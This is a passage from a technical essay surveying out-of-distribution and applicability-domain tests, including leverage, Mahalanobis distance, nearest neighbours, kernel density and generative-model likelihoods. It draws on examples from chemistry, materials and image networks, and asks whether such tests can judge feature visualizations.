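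The strength of the activations can still decide whether an image passes the test. For a layer with 2,048 activations and 100,000 training images, the usual cut-off is about 0.061. An optimized image with k = 16 has a leverage of 0.08, so the test rejects it. If another image activated the same neurons in the same proportions but at half the strength, its k would be 8 and its leverage 0.02, because leverage without an intercept grows with the square of the strength. The test would accept this second image.

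A fair comparison therefore has to match activation strength. The leverage splits exactly into k²/n and a remainder that measures how unusual the rest of the activation pattern is. A researcher can compare the optimized image with natural images that have the same k, so that any difference in leverage comes from the remainder. If no natural image reaches that k, she can stop the optimization earlier, at an activation that natural images reach. Natural images may not reach the k of the image optimized for the brain's face area, whose predicted response is four times that of a photograph of a face.

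### Empty centres and heavy tails

Like other tests based on distance from the centre, leverage works badly when the data form clusters. For example, a model might have 100 training molecules and one descriptor, with half the molecules near −3, half near 3, and a standard deviation of 0.3 within each cluster. Leverage is lowest at zero, where there are no molecules; it is 0.01 there and 0.02 in the middle of either cluster. The cut-off is 0.06, so the test accepts everything between about −6.7 and 6.7, including a molecule at 6, which is ten standard deviations from the centre of the nearest cluster.

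The activations of an image classifier tend to form a cluster for each class. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues therefore measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, using one covariance matrix for all classes. Using the nearest class average prevents an empty region between two classes from scoring best. But the method implicitly assumes that the activations within each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same spread.

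Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that many networks violate both assumptions. In a normal distribution with about a thousand dimensions, nearly all vectors in a class have similar lengths. In SwinV2, a large image classifier, the lengths varied far more, and longer activation vectors received higher distances whether or not the images were ordinary. Images that produced short vectors, including plain black and single-colour ones, therefore passed the test. To correct this, Müller and Hein divide each activation vector by its length before calculating the averages, the covariance matrix and the distances.

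They measured success by the share of unusual images that a test accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of ordinary images. With the remedy, this share fell from 58.2% to 31.3% for SwinV2 on a collection of photographs outside ImageNet's classes. Across 44 networks and five collections, it fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average, though three networks did not improve. In tests on 17 kinds of noise and other simple synthetic images, three networks had failed 5, 10 and 14 tests without the remedy and failed none with it.

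For optimized images, dividing by length would remove the difference between the two images with k = 16 and k = 8. This is a weaker control than matching the unit's activation, because the whole vector can have an ordinary length while a single unit responds far more strongly than it ever does to a photograph. Dividing by length also hides when all the activations are unnaturally strong, which may be a warning. Even with the remedy, the test accepted more than a third of the unusual photographs on average, so a low distance is limited evidence that an image is ordinary.

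### The Invisible Gorilla effect

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests for unusual images were better at detecting an unexpected object when its colour resembled what the network had learned to look at. This contradicts the common assumption that inputs less like the training data are easier to detect. The effect resembles a well-known psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

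They trained networks to classify skin lesions using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the added object and tested 40 detection methods on photographs that contained ink or charts. Lesions are reddish, so red ink counted as similar and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. For the Mahalanobis method, the AUC for telling marked images from ordinary ones was 31.5% higher with red ink than with black. On the real ink and chart images, methods that use hidden activations dropped by an average of 7.1 percentage points from similar to dissimilar colours, compared with 1.5 points for methods based mainly on the network's output.

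Photographs with red ink might differ from those with black ink in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts digitally, and the effect remained for most methods. Their experiment with chest X-rays is stronger evidence about the cause. The network was trained to recognize enlarged hearts, which look bright in an X-ray, and the Mahalanobis method was better at detecting small bright squares than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the method became better at detecting dark squares. What the network had learned to look at therefore affected which objects the test could detect.

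They suggest that changes in colour move the activations along directions in which the training data already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance penalizes such movements lightly, for the same reason that it accepted (2, 2) and rejected (2, −2). In one layer, the directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours tended to have higher variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The researchers then used images with charts to find the five most colour-sensitive directions, and removed those directions from the activations for images with ink. This narrowed the gap for several methods, which suggests that the layer still held usable evidence of the ink and that the distance gave it too little weight. Varying the colours of the training images had inconsistent effects.

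The study covered ink, charts and squares, so applying its findings to optimized images is an inference. If the suggested mechanism is right, a search could move an image's activations far along high-variance directions without raising the image's leverage much. The pattern with the lowest leverage for a given activation, F′Fw, is also weighted toward high-variance directions.

### Useful inputs with high leverage and misleading ones with low leverage

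Statisticians call a high-leverage point good if it follows the same relationship as the rest of the data, and bad if it does not. A molecule far from the others can lie exactly on the regression line, and including it in the training set makes the estimated slope more certain. But a small residual is weak evidence that a training compound is good. The variance of the residual is σ²(1 − h), where h is the compound's leverage, so a compound with a leverage close to 1 pulls the line towards itself and almost always has a small residual. *Cook's distance* checks for this by measuring how much the fitted model changes when a compound is left out. *Cracking ERα Y537S Resistance* (2026), a search for drugs against a mutated oestrogen receptor, reports about five compounds with a relatively strong influence. The researchers kept them after concluding that they did not significantly affect the model's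 overall performance.

An optimized image was never in the training set, so it cannot have influenced the model's fit, but it can still be the equivalent of a good high-leverage point. In the earlier two-input example, the search returned (5.0, 49.8) for a unit whose inputs both had a standard deviation of 1. The leverage test rejects this input because its D² is about 2,500, far above the cut-off of 8, even though the input shows which property largely determines the unit's activation.

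The opposite mistake occurs when the representation omits what makes an input unusual. Elsayad and Elsayad, who predicted how strongly molecules inhibit a family of zinc-containing enzymes, weighted leverage at only 0.20 in their combined domain score because leverage alone can miss new substructures. Similarity of molecular fragments received 0.45 and distance from the nearest training compounds 0.35. Even the combined score placed one candidate well inside the domain, although it had an unusual chemical group in place of the usual zinc-binding group. They kept the candidate but warned that its position in the domain could not confirm that it binds zinc.

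A network's layer can omit the relevant difference in the same way, and two images with the same activations in that layer have the same leverage. The gradient version can sometimes still distinguish them, because the gradients for weights in earlier layers also depend on the activations in those layers, where the two images may differ.

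## Distance to the training examples

Leverage measures how far a query lies from the centre of the training data. A nearest-neighbour test measures its distance to individual training examples instead, so an empty region between two clusters no longer looks safe. Klingspohn and colleagues included three scores of this kind in their comparison. If v₁ to vₖ are the vectors from the query to its k nearest training examples, nearest first, the scores are

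κ = ‖vₖ‖, γ = (‖v₁‖ + … + ‖vₖ‖)/k and δ = ‖(v₁ + … + vₖ)/k‖.

κ is the distance to the k-th neighbour, γ is the average distance to all k neighbours, and δ is the length of the average vector to them. Only δ depends on direction. Suppose a molecule has two descriptors and four neighbours, each at a distance of 1. If the neighbours surround it on four sides, the vectors cancel and δ is 0. If they all lie in nearly the same direction, δ is close to 1. κ and γ equal 1 in both cases, so only δ shows that the second molecule is at the edge of the data, where the model has to extrapolate. However, δ does not detect gaps between clusters. For a molecule midway between two clusters, with two neighbours 3 units away on each side, δ is 0 even though κ and γ are 3.

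In practice δ did worse than the others. With random forests and Euclidean distance, it ranked predictions significantly better than chance on one of the ten datasets, while γ and κ each did so on four. However, few of the test compounds can have required much extrapolation.

### Tanimoto similarity

For molecules, chemists often calculate these distances from a *fingerprint*, a list of ones and zeros that record which small substructures a molecule contains. If one molecule has a ones, another has b, and they share c, their *Tanimoto similarity* is

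T = c / (a + b − c),

and the distance is 1 − T. Take a toy fingerprint with eight entries: benzene ring, hydroxyl group, chlorine, methyl group, nitro group, amine, carboxylic acid and sulphur. The disinfectant 4-chlorophenol has the first three. Chlorocresol has the first four, so the two share three of the four substructures that either contains, and T is 0.75. 4-Nitrotoluene has a ring, a methyl group and a nitro group. It shares only the ring with 4-chlorophenol, out of five substructures in all, so T is 0.2.

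The formula ignores substructures that both molecules lack. This matters with long fingerprints, because two molecules with 50 ones each and none in common still match on 924 of 1,024 entries. Differences in size also lower T. If a small molecule has 5 ones and a large one has the same 5 plus 15 more, T is only 0.25.

### Uncertainty estimates outside the domain

Many QSAR models estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, tested whether those estimates become less reliable for unfamiliar molecules, in which case a domain test would still be useful. An estimate can be reliable even when the prediction is poor, as long as it correctly indicates how poor.

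For numerical properties they used *conformal prediction*, which gives an interval of the form

ŷ ± α·e^σ.

Here ŷ is a random forest's prediction and σ is the spread of its individual trees' predictions. The method chooses α so that about 68% of the intervals for a calibration set of measured compounds contain the measured value. Hosni and colleagues combined 20 such intervals for each prediction. For yes-or-no properties, they used Venn-ABERS, which also uses calibration compounds, to convert the forest's scores to probabilities. Neither method is reliable if the new compounds come from a different distribution than the calibration compounds.

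Suppose the training set contains no boronic acids, as in Hanser's example. None of the trees has learned what boron does, so they may all make similar predictions for a new boronic acid. Then σ is small and the interval is narrow, and α cannot correct this because the calibration set has no boronic acids either. A test based only on structure adds information to a calibrated estimate because it can detect the unfamiliar group even when the trees agree.

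Their test, nUNC, calculates a compound's average Tanimoto distance d̄ to its three nearest training compounds, then compares it with the same average for the training compounds themselves:

z = (d̄ − mean of training averages) / (standard deviation of training averages).

The fingerprints had 1,024 entries. The test places a compound outside the domain if its z is above about 1.64, a value that 5% of the training averages would exceed if they followed a normal distribution. For example, with a training mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the cut-off would be a distance of about 0.60.

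Random test sets resemble the training data too closely, so Hosni and colleagues avoided relying on them. For 24 public classification datasets, they tested on compounds that became available later than the training compounds. For 21 public regression datasets, they grouped similar compounds, kept the groups at least 0.3 apart in Tanimoto distance, and tested on groups absent from training. The agricultural company Syngenta supplied two more datasets, one on whether about 5,000 compounds persist in soil and one on log P for about 22,000. For these, the researchers repeatedly trained on everything measured up to a given date and tested on the next batch.

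In one regression dataset, on an enzyme called COX-2, the model's errors grew more than its intervals widened when it was tested on unfamiliar compounds. On a random test group, the typical error was 0.74, the average interval width was 1.35, and 69% of the intervals contained the measured value. On the unfamiliar compounds, the error was 26% larger but the intervals were only 10% wider, and 61% contained the measured value.

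The next table shows how often uncertainty estimates were worse outside the domain. It gives ranges because Hosni and colleagues used several measures of quality and, for the public classification data, two later test sets.

| Data | Type of split | Test compounds outside the domain | Cases where estimates were worse outside | Cases where this was statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
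| 12 drug-target datasets (classification) | Time | 57–96% | 25–92% | 0–50% |
| 12 toxicity datasets (classification) | Time | 2–4% | 67–100% | 0% |
| 21 drug-target datasets (regression) | Cluster | 0–90% | 60–95% | 0–20% |
| Syngenta soil persistence | Time | 15–39% | 75–100% | 0% |
| Syngenta log P | Time | 15–39% | 50–100% | 0–100% |

The clearest success was on log P. Inside the domain, the intervals reached the intended 68% coverage in two of the four periods and came very close in another, but they never reached it outside the domain. On the regression data with cluster splits, coverage was lower outside the domain in 75% of cases. Average coverage inside the domain came close to 68% on several datasets but did not reach it on any.

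The evidence is weaker than the direction of the results suggests. Many comparisons involved few compounds, with only 4 to 20 outside the domain in the toxicity datasets. For the cluster splits, only interval width differed significantly after correction for multiple testing. Wider intervals outside the domain show that the model's output partly reflected the greater uncertainty there, but they don't show that its estimates were unreliable. The test also depends on how varied the training set is. The toxicity datasets were the most diverse, so large distances were normal there and the test rejected few compounds.

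The same reasoning could apply to explanations. Suppose a researcher measures how well people predict units' responses after seeing 500 different visualizations, and finds that they choose correctly between two photographs 65% of the time. That figure is a calibrated estimate for similar visualizations, but it may not apply to a new one that resembles none of the 500. The relevant distance is to those 500 visualizations, because the 65% was measured on them, and not to the photographs used to train the network.

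### Nearest neighbours among activations

For images, a layer's activations can take the place of a fingerprint. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) took the activations of the second-to-last layer, divided each vector by its length, and used κ as the score. They set the cut-off to accept 95% of ordinary images. For ImageNet, with roughly 1.3 million training images and 2,048 activations per image, they set k to 1,000. Using a random 1% of the training images with k = 10 worked about as well, and so did replacing κ with γ.

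On a network trained in the usual way, the test accepted 54.7% of unusual images on average, compared with 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. It accepted 10.9% of close-up textures but 78.2% of photographs of places. Training the network to produce similar activations for images of the same class lowered the average to 38.5%. When the activation vectors were not divided by their length, the share of unusual images accepted rose by about 61 percentage points. Ordinary images produce longer activation vectors, so without this step they can be farther from each other than unusual images are from them.

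Better networks have since improved the results. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a nearest-neighbour test on the activations of DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, accepted 28.3% of unusual images on average. The share was 5.7% for photographs of plants and animals and 43.3% for places. Feature visualizations might be easier to detect than places because they often look more like textures, but none of these experiments included them.

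Some of the apparent failures may be due to the test images. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) examined the standard collections of "unusual" images and found an image that duplicated one in ImageNet. When they scored images by their highest cosine similarity to ImageNet, a cut-off that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 93.7% to 99.3% of the supposedly unusual ones. An image whose label is outside ImageNet's classes can still look like an ImageNet photograph, so a test that accepts it is not necessarily wrong. They also compared seven detection methods across 17 datasets, and each method accepted more than 80% of the unusual images in at least one dataset. A good average on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a test will work for another network or purpose.

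### Distances in 2,048 dimensions

High-dimensional distances can make an image with no distinctive features look more typical than real images. Suppose each activation vector consists of 2,048 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The difference between two such numbers has a variance of 2, so the squared distance between two vectors averages 2 × 2,048 = 4,096, with a standard deviation of 128. The distance is therefore about 64, give or take 1. The mean point, with every activation at zero, has a squared distance of about 2,048 from each vector, so it is about 45 away, closer than the vectors typically are to each other.

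Adding more data hardly helps. Even with a million training vectors, a typical new vector is about 60 away from its nearest neighbour. The mean point, which represents no real image, is closer than that to almost every training vector. Any upper limit on distance that accepts real images will therefore accept the mean point too. The distance score that Picard and colleagues used for their optimized baselines had a similar problem.

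By the same arithmetic, distance barely reflects the effect that activation maximization is meant to produce. If an optimized image raises one activation to 10 standard deviations above its mean and leaves the others ordinary, its typical distance from a training vector increases from 64.0 to only 64.8, which is less than the ordinary variation between pairs. The range tests described earlier would detect the extreme activation. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) divide the training images into clusters, record the lowest and highest value of each measured quantity in each cluster, and count how many of a new image's values fall outside those ranges. One extreme activation adds only one to the count, but a researcher can see which activation it was.

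Real activations are correlated, so their distances behave as if there were fewer dimensions. If the data varied in only 20 independent directions, about one training vector in fifty would be closer to a typical new vector than the mean point is, and nearest neighbours would be informative again. A researcher can check how serious the problem is for a given layer by comparing the mean point's distance to the training data with the nearest-neighbour distances of new photographs.

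Dividing each vector by its length does not necessarily solve the problem. For vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. If pairs of natural vectors have an average cosine of 0.25, the direction of their mean has an average cosine of √0.25 = 0.5 with each of them. An image that exaggerates what a class has in common can score higher than real photographs of the class for the same reason. The typical distance between two natural vectors is then about 1.22, but the typical distance from the mean direction to a natural vector is only 1.00. One partial remedy is to reject inputs unusually close to the training data as well as those unusually far from it. In the example with independent activations, a distance of 45 would stand out against nearest-neighbour distances of about 60.

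### Convex hulls and extrapolation

In many dimensions, even ordinary points are at the edge of the data. The neighbours of a typical point in the example all lie toward the centre, so δ is large for real images too. The convex hull test runs into the same difficulty. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the hull of N points almost certainly contains a new point if N is above

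2^(d/2) / d,

and almost certainly does not if N is below it. At 100 dimensions this is already about 11 trillion points.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern with real images. When they randomly selected 10 of the 512 activations from a network trained on ImageNet, 90% of new ImageNet images fell inside the training images' hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 activations and 1% with 30. Since networks classify new images well, the researchers concluded that being outside the hull does not indicate that a model will perform badly.

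New points usually fall outside the convex hull of the training examples because of the geometry of high-dimensional data, whether or not the model is a neural network. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. Even in two dimensions, if all the data lie on a circle, every point is outside the hull of the others. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that when there are more dimensions than training examples, the hull lies within a flat slice of the space, where a new point will almost never fall.

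*Over-parameterization* (2022) says that test images lie outside the convex hull of the training examples but describes the extent of extrapolation as "significant yet limited", so a point's distance from the hull may matter more than whether it is inside or outside. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), which concerns optimization over learned models, discusses enlarging the hull by a margin because the hull may be too strict.

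Using straight lines to define what lies between two examples is also a problem. Balestriero and colleagues generated data along a single curve that winds through many dimensions, and new points on the curve still fell outside the hull unless the training set was enormous. They present this as evidence that simple underlying structure does not prevent extrapolation. It could equally show that the definition is too crude, because a model that had learned the shape of the curve would only need to fill in between neighbouring points on it. They themselves say that their results challenge the current definition.

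For optimized images, a convex hull test on pixels gives nearly the opposite of a useful answer. It would reject nearly every new photograph but accept the average of any two training photographs, such as a double exposure of a cat and a truck, and the average of all of them, a grey blur. Saying that a feature visualization requires extrapolation, meaning that it lies outside the hull, therefore does not distinguish it from the photographs it is supposed to explain.

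### Whether a counterfactual connects to real examples

A counterfactual explanation can be close to the training data and still depend on a quirk of the model. For example, a lender's random forest might approve applicants in a small range of incomes around 31,000 but refuse those just above and below it, although nobody in the training data had an income in that range. The search could return an income in that range as the counterfactual for a refused applicant. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose that a counterfactual should be *justified*, meaning that a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the model's prediction stays the same along the whole path. In practice, they replace the path with a chain of points, each less than a small distance ε from the next.

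To measure the risk, they drew a sphere around each case, extending to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They filled each sphere with random points, grouped the points that the model assigned to that other class, and checked whether each group connected to a training example, searching farther out when necessary. Across five combinations of dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of cases had some unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The 81% was for data on whether defendants reoffend, where on average 26.6% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

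Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing search methods on the cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the resulting explanations were justified, depending on the method and dataset, with a range of 94% to 98% on the reoffending data. Most explanations were therefore justified even in these high-risk cases, and the lowest figures came from two small datasets often used as examples, though Laugel and colleagues describe the results as a failure of the methods.

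The test also misses unrealistic counterfactuals. A logistic regression divides the space with one flat boundary, so all points on the approved side are connected. Laugel and colleagues note that such a model never has unjustified counterfactuals. A counterfactual in which a 22-year-old has been in her job for ten years would pass, because a path connects her altered application to those of older applicants whom the model approved. Nearest-neighbour distance could catch this case, since no real applicant has that combination of age and experience.

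It is unclear how well the idea extends to images. All the experiments used data with few dimensions, where random points can fill the space around a case. Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples count as justified under the paper's definition. If so, checking for a connection to real examples would do little to separate evidence from artifacts in image networks. A researcher could still try a version of the test on a feature visualization by looking for a path from a photograph to the visualization along which the unit stays strongly active. Failing to find one would be a reason to suspect the visualization, though in so many dimensions the search could easily miss a path that exists.

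### Comparing a visualization with its neighbours

A leverage or density test gives an interpreter only a score, but a nearest-neighbour search also retrieves natural images that she can look at. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses such images to explain why an input is unusual. The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 5, then gave it an 8, which it labelled as a 3. They displayed the closest training 3s and the closest examples of other digits. The 8 looked different from the 3s and was closer to the 2s in the network's activations, so a user could see that the label was doubtful. This comparison can be informative even though the score alone often fails to detect unfamiliar inputs. At the usual cut-off, the method accepted 44% of the unfamiliar digits as familiar.

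For a feature visualization, the interpreter could retrieve the photographs most similar to it and group them by how strongly they activate the unit. Suppose the visualization for a "golf ball" unit shows a dimpled sphere on a green background. If the similar photographs that activate the unit show golf balls, and the ones that don't activate it show tennis balls on grass, she can conclude that the dimples matter more than the green. The method should also expose the networks that Geirhos and colleagues altered. If the visualization for a unit that responds to feathers shows a donut, the most similar photographs would show donuts, and the unit would not respond to them. No one has tried this on feature visualizations, but Ponce and colleagues did something similar with real neurons when they showed that photographs more like a neuron's synthetic image excited it more.

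Distances measured in the activations of a separate encoder make a better test than distances measured in the layer that feeds directly into the unit. In that layer, images with similar activations must activate the unit to a similar degree, so agreement is partly guaranteed. The interpreter also needs to see the distances, because every image, even static, has a nearest neighbour. If the closest photograph to a patch of static is a gravel path, she may conclude that the unit detects gravel. She can guard against this by checking whether the gravel path activates the unit at all, and whether it is as close to the static as photographs usually are to their nearest neighbours.

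## Density estimates and generative models

A nearest-neighbour test considers only the few training examples closest to a query. *Kernel density estimation* (KDE), the density method that adds up a small bump around every training example, uses all of them. With n training molecules x₁ to xₙ and one descriptor, the estimated density at x is

p̂(x) = [ K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h) ] / (nh),

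where K, the *kernel*, is the shape of the bump and h, the *bandwidth*, sets its width. A common choice is the Epanechnikov kernel, for which K(u) is 0.75(1 − u²) when u is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. A training molecule more than h away then adds nothing.

Suppose six training molecules have descriptor values of −3.2, −3.0, −2.8, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, and h is 1. At −3 three bumps overlap, with heights of 0.72, 0.75 and 0.72, so the density is 2.19/6, or about 0.37. At 2 only the edge of one bump contributes, and the density is 0.045. At 0, in the middle of the gap, the density is zero, although leverage and convex-hull tests would both accept a molecule there.

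KDE also distinguishes a crowded region from a single outlier. If a seventh training molecule had a value of 10, a new molecule at 10 would be at distance zero from its nearest neighbour, but its density would be only about a third of the density at −3. The main weakness of KDE is that its results depend on the bandwidth. With h = 4 instead of 1, the density at 0 would be 87% of the density at −3, and the gap would almost disappear.

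### Density tests for models of materials

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, built a domain test on this estimate. They rescale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then calculate

d = 1 − p̂(x) / (highest density at any training example).

The score d is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 where no bump reaches. In the six-molecule example, a molecule at 2 has d = 0.88. The test accepts a material if its d is below a cut-off.

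To choose the cut-off and judge the test, they needed materials already labelled as inside or outside the domain. No such labels exist, so they tried four ways of defining them. Under the first, a material is in the domain if a chemist would consider it similar to the training materials. For a model trained on impurities in certain metals, for example, noble gases are outside. Under the second, a material is in the domain if the model's error on it is smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. The third applies a similar standard to the typical error of a group of materials with similar d. Under the fourth, such a group is in the domain if the model's uncertainty estimates for it are more accurate than a simple baseline's.

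The study used four real datasets and one synthetic one. The real datasets cover how easily impurity atoms move through metals, how radiation makes steel brittle, how strong steel alloys are, and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. The models were random forests and ensembles of neural networks, support vector regressors and linear regressions. Unfamiliar test cases came from dividing the data into clusters and leaving out one cluster at a time.

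The next table gives two measures of success. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted cases that are in the domain) with recall (the share of in-domain cases that the test accepts). The last column shows average precision, computed over all possible cut-offs, minus the share of cases that are in the domain. A random ranking would have an average precision roughly equal to that share.

| Definition of "in domain" | Comparisons | F1 at the best cut-off | Gain over a random ranking |
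|---|---|---|---|
| Chemically similar | 6 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Small error on a single case | 20 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
| Small typical error in a group | 20 | 0.76 to 1.00 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| Accurate uncertainty in a group | 20 | 0 to 1.00 | −0.03 to 0.82 |

Density was somewhat informative under every definition, but the F1 scores make the test look better than it is. If 62% of cases are in the domain, a test that accepts every case has a precision of 0.62, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77. The published figures for random forests on single superconductors are the same. In seven of the 20 single-case comparisons, the best cut-off accepted nearly every case.

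F1 was 1.00 in 16 of the 20 comparisons of grouped errors. However, the groups were based on d itself, and Schultz and colleagues chose each cut-off on the same groups they used to score it, which they acknowledge can cause overfitting. Uncertainty quality was the hardest to predict, with two comparisons slightly worse than a random ranking.

The answer also depends on how much error the user tolerates. For random forests on the synthetic data, precision fell from 0.93 to 0.19 when the researchers reduced the tolerated error to a hundredth of its original value, because good and bad predictions then had similar densities. On the impurity data, going from 25 or 50 features to larger sets of up to 1,000 lowered F1 by about 0.09. The researchers did not test images, though they suggest applying KDE to a network's internal representation. Ground truth would also be an open question for optimized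 images, since all their numerical definitions are based on the model's errors rather than a viewer's.

### Generative models that prefer foreign images

Kernel density estimates fail on raw pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each). If these were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, two pictures would be 78 apart, give or take 1. A kernel centred on one picture would then reach almost no others with a bandwidth of 70 and nearly all of them with a bandwidth of 85.

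For images, researchers therefore use *generative models*, neural networks that learn a distribution over images. Many of these can calculate or approximate log p(x), the log likelihood of an image. PixelCNN, for example, predicts each pixel value from the values before it and multiplies the probabilities. A flow turns an image into simple random noise through reversible steps and tracks how much each step stretches or shrinks the space. The obvious domain test accepts an image if its log likelihood is above a cut-off.

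*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) found that this test can fail badly. It trained several types of generative model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 images. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) found the same thing, and also that models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

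One explanation is that the foreign images are simpler. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as especially likely in that case. A close-up of a house number has large smooth areas, so each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) points out a benefit of this simplicity, that a model may compress another dataset even better than the one it was trained on.

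For flows simple enough to analyse, Nalisnick et al. traced the difference to the data's location and variance and the model's curvature. To see the role of variance, suppose a model has learned a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and the foreign data have the same centre but half the variance. The foreign data lie closer to the peak, so their average log likelihood is higher by 3,072/4 = 768, even though the model fits its own data exactly.

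In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) blame the model's design instead. Many generative models represent images by transforming a distribution with a single peak, although real datasets may have several clusters. When they used a mixture with several peaks, the likelihood of the foreign images fell for both the clothing and digits pair and the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair. These explanations are compatible, since a poorly designed model can also favour simple images for other reasons.

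### Typical sets

Samples can be rare where the density is highest. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the log density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so the density is highest at the origin. The squared norm of a sample averages 3,072, so a typical sample has a norm of about 55, and almost no samples fall near the origin. Yet the log density at the origin is higher than at a typical sample by about 3,072/2 = 1,536, which makes the density there about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high.

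Samples almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. At half the typical distance from the origin, the density is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times as high as it is for a typical sample. But halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions makes its volume about 10⁹²⁵ times smaller, so the chance that a sample falls within half the typical distance is less than 1 in 10⁴²⁴. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, which is part of what statisticians call the *typical set*. For images, the origin might correspond to a flat grey picture, to which a model could assign a high density although no photograph looks like it.

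*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes rejecting inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as unusually low. In the example, the log density of samples has a standard deviation of about 39, and the log density at the origin is about 39 standard deviations above the average, so the origin fails the test. The test detected the foreign data in several of the difficult cases. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different test and argues that the failure of likelihood cut-offs does not prove that the generative model is wrong.

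A typicality test still reduces an image to one number. The point with a first value of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else passes because it has the same log density as a typical sample, but a sample with even one value that extreme would almost never occur. Similarly, an optimized image could have an ordinary likelihood while being very unusual in the one respect that activates the unit.

### The choice of coordinates

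Densities also change with the units used to describe the data. Suppose a pixel's stored value v is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the amount of light it represents is u = v². Both numbers contain the same information. The density of v is 1 for every pixel, but the density of u is 1/(2v), which is 5 for a dark pixel with v = 0.1 and 0.56 for a bright one with v = 0.9. A test that rejects densities below 1 would therefore accept both pixels if it used v, but reject the bright one if it used u.

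Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that better models cannot fully solve the problem, because even a perfect density estimate ranks inputs differently in different coordinates. This happens in low dimensions too. A typicality test has the same weakness. In coordinates where the data are uniform, every ordinary input has the same density, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density-based test needs explicit prior knowledge about which differences matter.

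*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the best possible detector if the foreign data are uniformly distributed. This is consistent with Le Lan and Dinh, because whether data are uniform depends on the coordinates. Järve and colleagues changed the coordinates by training their generative model on a classifier's activations instead of pixels.

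### Detection with diffusion models

*Diffusion models* learn to remove noise from images. They can also estimate an image's likelihood, but this works poorly as a domain test. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared detectors on 12 pairs drawn from four image datasets. The average AUC was 0.584 for diffusion likelihood and 0.701 for a typicality test, where 0.5 is chance.

Another approach adds noise to an image, has the model remove it, and treats a large difference from the original as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. This can fail because the model sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar images more accurately than familiar ones. Suppose every training example is either −1 or +1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The model often cannot tell which of the two the original value was, so its best guess is usually somewhere in between. The average squared error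 is about 0.8 for a training example, but about 0.2 for an input of 0, which never occurs in the data. Javid and colleagues prove a many-dimensional version of this, in which the unfamiliar data lie midway between two sheets of training data.

The paper's own detector, DUO, adds a second measurement, in which it nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how strongly a layer inside the diffusion model reacts. In the example, the model's guess for an input near 0 changes quickly as the input moves, because a small step makes one of the two values more plausible. The combined score reached an average AUC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method. It separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly (0.986) but scored only 0.544 at separating faces from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Detection has therefore improved a great deal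 since 2019, but its accuracy still depends heavily on which images count as foreign. None of these comparisons included optimized images.

### The closest distribution with a given activation

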